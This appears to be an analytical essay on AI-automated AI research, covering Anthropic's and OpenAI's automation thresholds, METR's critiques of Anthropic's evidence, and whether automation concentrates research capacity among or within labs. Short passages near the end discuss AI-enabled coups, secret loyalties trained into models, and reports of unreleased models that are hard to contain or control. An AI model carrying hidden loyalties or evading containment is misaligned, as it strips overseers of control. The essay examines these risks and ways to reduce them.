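Anthropic tested models against its 2025 replacement threshold largely by asking its own staff. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it had seven technical employees spend more than two hours each trying the model on their own research tasks. They took notes on its strengths and weaknesses and estimated how much more productive it made them. None of them thought it could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher.

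Six of the seven estimated their productivity gain, giving figures of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, for a median of 25%. The person who reported doubling their output now mainly managed several agents, and still didn't think the model could replace a junior researcher. Four of the seven attributed most of their gain to Claude Code rather than to improvement in the model.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported larger gains, with a median self-reported uplift of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of more than 3 times. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, highlighted these figures and the model's near-maximum score on Anthropic's tests of AI research. Once a model passes nearly every test, the tests can no longer show that it falls short of a threshold, so Anthropic had to rely more on its staff's opinions.

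In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

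The March 2026 poll was much larger, with 130 respondents, and their median estimate was a fourfold gain in output. But a model can multiply someone's output without being able to do their job.

### METR's objections

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the Opus 4.6 survey in detail. METR agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

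The answer options for the key question were too coarse. All 16 people would have chosen the lowest option whether they thought the chance that Claude could replace a junior researcher within three months was 1% or 40%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey began by telling staff that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model required the next level of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table of questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and they may have found it harder to defend those answers in conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

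One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. In fact, after the follow-ups, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer the question. METR also doubted that people who hadn't used a model for long could judge how much it might do with better software.

METR's broadest objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Progress could accelerate enormously before AI fully automates research, for example if agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the overall direction. Every respondent could then truthfully say that Claude couldn't replace a researcher, even though the danger the threshold is meant to detect was already present.

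METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly because of its own tests and because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating any field of research. A model that Anthropic has just trained, or uses only internally, has no such public track record.

Outside evaluators were also running out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poorly which measures of success to focus on.

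### Just under two

In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the revised threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before because its best tests no longer distinguished between the models.

The question was now whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version of the report, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that its overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

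The public statement that the factor was less than 2 was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, but it was misleading. A factor of 1.2 is also less than 2, and would have put Anthropic far from its threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its November review, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an "early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. So METR disagreed with Anthropic less about whether the models had crossed the threshold than about how Anthropic described being so close to it.

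Part of the difficulty is deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had been important in sustaining the faster pace. When it released Mythos Preview in April, it had interviewed the people behind the model's advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would have revealed how it made the advances.

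### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic announced its next change of position in documents for investors. In a securities filing on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its assessment three days later, estimating that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

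On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

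The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. Zinner defends including expectations because benchmark scores reflect research already done. If a lab waits until the scores clearly show a doubling, the models responsible may already have spent months helping to build their successors.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company can check the forecast. The filing gives no date or figure for the acceleration and doesn't identify the models that would cause it. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. A company could also use the same freedom to postpone its obligations by forecasting slower progress.

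It's unclear what the determination changed in practice. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". The replacement route played no part in the determination. Anthropic said in its system card that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers.

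### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI also describes its research goals in terms of jobs. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reports that in October 2025 the company's chief executive set goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, meaning an AI that can handle entire research projects on its own. OpenAI hopes to reach these targets, whereas the levels in its Preparedness Framework are warnings.

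OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The measurements include the 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human labour, the growing number of experiments and the rising success rates. None of them tests whether the system can do an intern's job.

The definition of the intern allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate, so OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the goal. A human intern who needed help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed might still be a good intern, but a manager wouldn't leave them in charge of a project.

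The second milestone, now set for March 2028, is harder to reach and even more loosely defined. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, "enabling iterative improvements". It reports "strong progress", citing agents' greater success at longer and more complex tasks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so this evidence is mostly about the parts of a researcher's job that agents already do best.

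Reaching the milestone might not put a model at OpenAI's Critical level, since a competent automated researcher needn't be superhuman. But thousands of them working at once could greatly speed up progress. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Kahn reports that when the company announced its intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

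### Replacing people or speeding up progress?

A replacement test gives an early warning. In its framework, OpenAI calls a superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and a fivefold speed-up a lagging one. In principle, a lab can give a new model a junior researcher's tasks before it is in wide use, but can measure the model's effect on progress only after months of use. A replacement test also applies to a particular model, so the lab knows which one to restrict. Anthropic's November decision, by contrast, concerns the company's overall rate of progress, and the filing doesn't name a model.

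A lab can double its pace of progress while still needing every researcher. Suppose agents do 80% of each person's work in almost no time. Everyone then works about five times as fast, which by Greenblatt's formula is roughly enough to double overall progress. But nobody is replaceable, because each person still does the other 20%. Anthropic's current replacement test is even stricter, since the model must stand in for all of the company's researchers and engineers.

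The jobs also change as agents take over parts of them. If junior researchers now spend their days checking agents' work, a model that could do everything a junior researcher did in 2024 might still be unable to do the job in 2026. A lab that compares each new model with its current staff could therefore keep finding that the model can't quite replace them.

A speed test avoids these problems and is closer to the companies' fear that capabilities will advance faster than safeguards. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab's progress averaged 1 point a year, then rose to 1.9 points because people invented a new training method. AI then raises it to 2.5 points. That is more than double the original pace, but only 1.3 times the recent one. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by also comparing progress with the company's fastest extended period without much help from AI, though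 the company then has to decide which period that was.

A speed test can also miss some of the danger. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, a lab short of chips could hand all its research to AI and progress only slightly faster. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, even unlimited labour would improve the lab's methods only about 1.3 times as fast. That small speedup would not trigger a speed test, even though hardly anyone at the company might still understand how its models were made. This is a good reason to keep a replacement test too, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do.

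Neither test measures gradual change very well. Anthropic's index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, could help. It would show agents taking over more of the work long before they could replace everyone, even if benchmark scores had not yet risen. Anthropic proposed publishing it with measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates its computing power. The index would need an outside check because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

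Speed still seems the better main test for deciding when to tighten safeguards, because a lab's progress can become dangerously fast without the lab replacing anyone. But in October, METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With a threshold of 2, a lab that wants to act before its pace doubles therefore has to start when its central estimate is well below 2.

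## Does automation concentrate research capacity in a few developers?

Automation could widen the gap between AI developers or narrow it. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies with the best AI should benefit most. They could build better models sooner, earn more from them and buy more chips, which would help them stay ahead. But their competitors have AI agents too, and a small group with good agents may now be able to do research that used to take a large company.

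The argument that automation widens the gap between the leading labs and other developers depends on four advantages of the leading labs: better models, cheaper agents, private knowledge and more chips. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Stronger models inside the labs

Labs use new models in their own research before customers can. Anthropic's research staff were working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company released it in April. A head start of a few weeks gives a lab little advantage by itself, but the advantage would be far larger if labs kept their best models to themselves for longer or never released them.

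Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. Evidence that companies were delaying releases was limited then, but has since grown. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some of the unreleased models' capabilities are public. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

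The labs clearly have better models than their customers do, though how much this speeds up their research is less clear. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills, but they were anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. They also said the models are hard to contain or control in tests, which makes them less useful as researchers. A lab that can run a model only in a locked-down environment, and has to check everything it does, may gain little over a competitor using last month's public version. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it made its research environments more secure.

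### Agents at cost

The median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in November. An outside group of ten would have to pay about $6 million a year to match that, while OpenAI gives up only what it spends on the chips or could have earned by using them elsewhere. The gap has been growing quickly. Emberson estimated that researchers' use was recently doubling about every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That pace can't last long, since a year of it would multiply use by 4,096, but even a few months of it would raise the cost of matching OpenAI far beyond most outside budgets.

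OpenAI's staff also use agents more consistently than its customers do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at the company uses Codex, while adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven. However, the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so at least some of this difference may be temporary.

University researchers work with smaller budgets. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 for a whole research project, an amount the median OpenAI researcher would use up in a day and a quarter. But a lack of money wasn't what held those agents back.

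Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models and large budgets for running them could reinforce each other. This is plausible, but nobody has done a controlled comparison between OpenAI and a competitor with less of either. Heavy use of agents is also not limited to AI developers, because any rich company can pay list prices for public models.

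### Private knowledge

A lab's agents can search internal code, past experiments and notes on failures that outsiders can't access, and researchers rarely publish their failures. For example, the detector agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could have skipped several tests and spent the time on something better if it had been given Viet Nguyen's notes on earlier failures.

Anthropic evidently considers its private knowledge valuable, because it redacted much of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors. But we can't tell from the redactions how much that knowledge helps agents, or how soon competitors would have discovered it themselves. A lab could test how much it helps by giving identical agents the same research problem and letting only half of them use its records. Until a lab does this, private knowledge is the weakest part of the case for concentration.

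### Revenue and chips

The link between revenue and chips has the best evidence. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The companies spend much of this money on computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

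Epoch AI also estimated how much compute each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025. It converted every type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
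| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These totals include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. A university group with 100 H100s would need about 24 years to do as many calculations as those chips can do in a day, and a group with eight would need about 300 years.

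Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but caught up with it in revenue a few months later, so the table doesn't show that the company with the most chips always wins. The feedback from revenue to chips may keep newcomers out of the leading group without determining which company leads it. It is also hard to tell how much of the revenue comes from automated research. Anthropic's long-term revenue growth was already about tenfold a year, and companies like it were attracting customers well before agents wrote most of their code.

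As leading labs' agents improve, competition for chips could price other researchers out of the market, even if nobody intends it. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour when Todd wrote in early 2026. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but had just risen by 30% in four months. Suppose a leading lab's agents can produce $10 worth of research per chip-hour and a university's can produce $3. Both will rent chips at $2 an hour, but only the lab will at $5.

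### Who owns the chips?

Frontier labs don't own most of the world's AI chips. Two of the biggest, OpenAI and Anthropic, own hardly any and mainly rent the chips they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's supply, because Google rents out much of the rest or uses it for other things.

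Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also found that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. These companies may have more power than the labs over who can do frontier research, since a lab that loses its cloud contracts can't continue its research. But competition among the five for customers can help a new lab, as long as it can pay.

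Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The top labs can therefore expand their compute faster than world chip production grows by taking a larger share of the total. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI expects them to keep doing this in 2026 but says it can't continue forever. Once the top labs have most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the supply. Their growth might then slow, but much less compute would be left for anyone else.

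### What could narrow the gap?

Agents make some kinds of talent less scarce. A small group that couldn't hire experts in running large experiments can now get agents to do much of that work. Since agents are better at engineering than at judgement, they probably most help groups with good ideas but few engineers, such as many university groups.

Anthropic says that agents increasingly let a company match the output of one with ten times as many staff, but it gives no data and was writing about companies in general. If the same is true of AI developers, it also applies to Anthropic's own 5,300 employees. A start-up that becomes ten times as productive is still just as far behind a larger competitor that does the same, unless the competitor has run out of useful work for its extra labour. Anthropic also describes large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources",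 which would favour the companies with the most of both.

Methods also spread between developers. The small Portuguese-language project, for example, could adopt the Muon optimizer because its inventors had published it. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and developers can learn a lot by studying a competitor's public model or training on its answers.

Automation may weaken some of the ways knowledge spreads between developers. If agents do most of a project, fewer people know how it was done, and the instructions and records stay at the lab when someone leaves. Keeping the best models internal would also slow copying, because competitors can't imitate a model they can't use. A lab could still publish as much as before, but it may see more reason to hide a method that its own agents can develop further within days.

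### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify it without the developer's permission, so these models limit how much a lab gains by withholding its own. Several groups, including Epoch AI and a British government institute, have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its work on the question, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's findings. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

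| What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, earlier estimate | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

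The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate how well open models perform. Developers can tune a model for tests they can see, and the questions may end up in its training data. Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its maker, Moonshot AI, chose to publish. That is impressive for a model anyone can download, but the choice of benchmarks may have favored it.

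A lag in months also doesn't measure how much less capable the open models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of model capability. GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. If the frontier speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, and would correspond to 16 at twice the pace.

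All of these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed models. If a lab has been using a stronger model internally for three months, a four-month lag is closer to seven months. The longer lag is the relevant one for research capacity.

Open-weight models can be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Smaller groups can pay a cloud company to run the model, but that still takes money. They also depend on Moonshot AI, Z.ai and a few others to keep giving away models that cost a lot to train.

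Even so, a lag of four to ten months is short. A small group can use a free model to do what the leading labs' agents could do less than a year earlier. If agents were all that mattered, no lab could stay far ahead for long.

### Equal agents, unequal groups

Suppose everyone had the same agents. Group A has 20 researchers and 100 units of research compute, while group B has 200 researchers and 10 units. Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute gives their relative progress, where *w* is the weight on labour:

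*A's progress ÷ B's progress = (20 ÷ 200)^w × (100 ÷ 10)^(1 − w) = 10^(1 − 2w)*

| Weight on labour (*w*) | A's progress relative to B's |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.79× |
| 0.5 | 1× |
| 0.4 | 1.58× |
| 0.3 | 2.51× |
| 0.2 | 3.98× |

With Greenblatt's central weight of 0.55, the group with more people is somewhat faster. If the weight is 0.2 instead, the group with more chips is four times as fast as the other.

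If agents make every researcher five times as productive, labour rises fivefold in both groups and the ratio between them stays the same. Agents that help both groups equally would therefore neither concentrate research capacity nor spread it.

That result depends on the weights staying fixed, and they might not. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, compute matters more as labour becomes plentiful. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 for a lab midway between the two groups, with about 63 researchers and 32 units of compute. Without agents, A progresses 0.85 times as fast as B. If agents make the researchers in both groups ten times as productive, A speeds up about sixfold and B by only 11%, because B lacks the compute to run more experiments. A then progresses 4.6 times as fast as B.

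Agents that replace researchers, instead of helping them, would also favour A. Suppose each group gets 1,000 agents that can do a researcher's whole job. A then has the equivalent of 1,020 researchers and B has 1,200, so B's larger staff gives it little advantage. Even with a weight of 0.55 on labour, A would be about 2.6 times as fast as B. B might not be able to run 1,000 agents, since they need chips too.

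The example leaves out most of what could help B. Its researchers may have better ideas, or find experiments that need fewer chips. B can copy A's published methods, which usually takes far fewer resources than inventing them, and it can use its results to raise money and rent more compute. The example also leaves out A's private records and any better models A has kept for itself. And it compares only the groups' speeds, which doesn't show how far ahead A is. If B can copy everything A discovers within four months, A can be four times as fast and never be more than four months ahead.

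Still, the calculation shows why access to good agents may not be enough to keep up with frontier labs. Researchers whose work needs little compute, such as those studying learning theory or testing a public model's behaviour, could gain as much from agents as anyone at those labs. But outside researchers who want to improve how frontier models are trained will probably fall further behind, because that work needs much more compute.

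### Concentration inside a lab

Automation could also concentrate power within a single company, even one with many strong competitors. The people who run a company normally need staff to carry out their plans, and those staff can object, refuse, resign or tell someone outside. AI agents that do the same work may do none of these things.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could make coups easier. Leaders trying to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and have often failed because too few did. AI systems that could do those jobs and were loyal to one person or a small group would remove that need. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer could train secret loyalties into a model that other people then use without knowing. A third danger is that a few people might have sole access to AI that is very good at skills such as strategy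 or hacking. Automated research could make this more likely, because a lab that improves its models very quickly may end up with AI capabilities that nobody outside it has.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* focuses more on power that builds up unnoticed. A company could repeatedly use its models to develop better ones without releasing anything that would alert the public or the government. The people running it might end up with abilities no institution was prepared to check, without breaking any law or planning to seize power.

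The number of people who know about serious wrongdoing can greatly affect whether anyone reports it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is over 99% if 500 people know, but 18% if 20 know. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent, since one person who speaks up may encourage others. Members of a small team might also understand the project better and be more likely to notice a problem, but the team's leaders can choose people they expect to keep quiet.

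One objection is that labs haven't shrunk. Anthropic has far more employees than it did before coding agents, and they evidently talk, because Mills could not otherwise have written about the unreleased models. This is a fair point about the present, but total headcount matters less than the number of people who know what the most advanced agents are doing, which could fall even while a company hires thousands of people in sales.

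A company's leaders also depend on outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a cloud company or a government could cut them off. This check works only if someone outside notices in time. Outsiders can use power capacity and financial records to estimate roughly how many chips a lab has, but they can't tell from a data centre's electricity use whether its agents are serving customers or designing the next model.

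Agents may not be as obedient as the argument assumes. Developers can train them to refuse illegal orders, and a lab that records everything its agents do has evidence that a conversation between two executives would not leave. But whoever controls the training and the records could change both, so people outside that small group need to check them. Replacing staff with AI is also risky for the leaders, because using agents to get around human objections removes the people who could stop the agents if they turned out to have goals of their own.

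As fewer people take part in important decisions at a lab, fewer are in a position to notice and stop a bad one. This concern is easier to defend than the fear of a coup, because the evidence above doesn't show that anyone at a lab is planning one, and taking over a country would require much more than fast AI research. Several employees at frontier companies told Mills they thought executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, but those executives still need employees like these to build the models.

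### Would disclosure help?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that the car industry's approach of testing a product for safety before selling it doesn't suit AI, because a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. An unreleased model can also concentrate research capacity in the lab that uses it, and a rule that takes effect only when a model is released would not prevent that.

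*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sets out what companies should report about models they use internally, in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage and governance are the most relevant to concentration. A company could report the share of its research that agents do, how much compute those agents use, how long it has been using a model that outsiders can't access, and how many people can change the agents' instructions or see their records.

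OpenAI says it and other companies should be required to publicly track how close they are to AI that builds its own successors. Its reports show that a lab can publish quite detailed figures. But OpenAI decides what to measure, and between September and November it changed how it counts successes. A legal requirement could at least make the figures comparable between companies.

Full disclosure would carry risks. Publishing research methods would help smaller developers catch up, but it would also help developers with poor safeguards. News that one lab had doubled its pace might push others to hurry. A company could instead give sensitive details to the government in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress should see METR's full report. Congress could then read the redacted parts, though the public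 would still have to trust what officials said about them.

Disclosure seems more useful against concentration inside a lab than between labs. It partly makes up for the loss of staff who would once have noticed a problem, but it doesn't give other organizations more chips.

### Outside access and public compute

Labs could give outside researchers earlier and cheaper access to their strongest models. Giving 100 researchers as much agent use as the median researcher at OpenAI would cost $60 million a year at list prices, or about 0.1% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Those researchers could do their own work and also check the company's claims about its models.

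Some of these models may be unsafe to release. Outsiders could use them in the lab's own secure environment, as its employees do, but the lab would then see everything they did and could end their access at any time. Some people suggested to Mills that companies instead keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for fields such as science and mathematics. But labs have the least reason to sell products that help competitors do AI research, so this approach could spread many of AI's benefits widely while leaving the ability to improve AI with a few companies.

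Public compute addresses the shortage in the two-group example more directly. At $2 an hour, renting 1% as many H100s as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $300 million a year, which a government could easily afford. Matching the half that OpenAI used for research would cost about $15 billion a year. That would be a very large programme, and it would have to keep growing to keep up with OpenAI, whose spending has roughly tripled since the end of 2025.

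The smaller programme could still do a lot of good. Shared among 100 university groups, it would give each about 174 chips, enough to run about 500 experiments a year on the scale of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which gave each agent 3,000 chip-hours. Groups could run open-weight models on the same chips without needing a frontier lab's permission or paying its prices. They could test whether published methods work, study how models fail and train researchers who don't depend on a lab for a job.

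They couldn't train a frontier model, and a programme this size shouldn't be expected to produce a competitor to OpenAI. The programme would also need to secure chips. If a government rents them from the same cloud companies as everyone else while supply is short, it pushes up the price, and small groups that didn't get a share of the public programme may be the first to drop out of the market.
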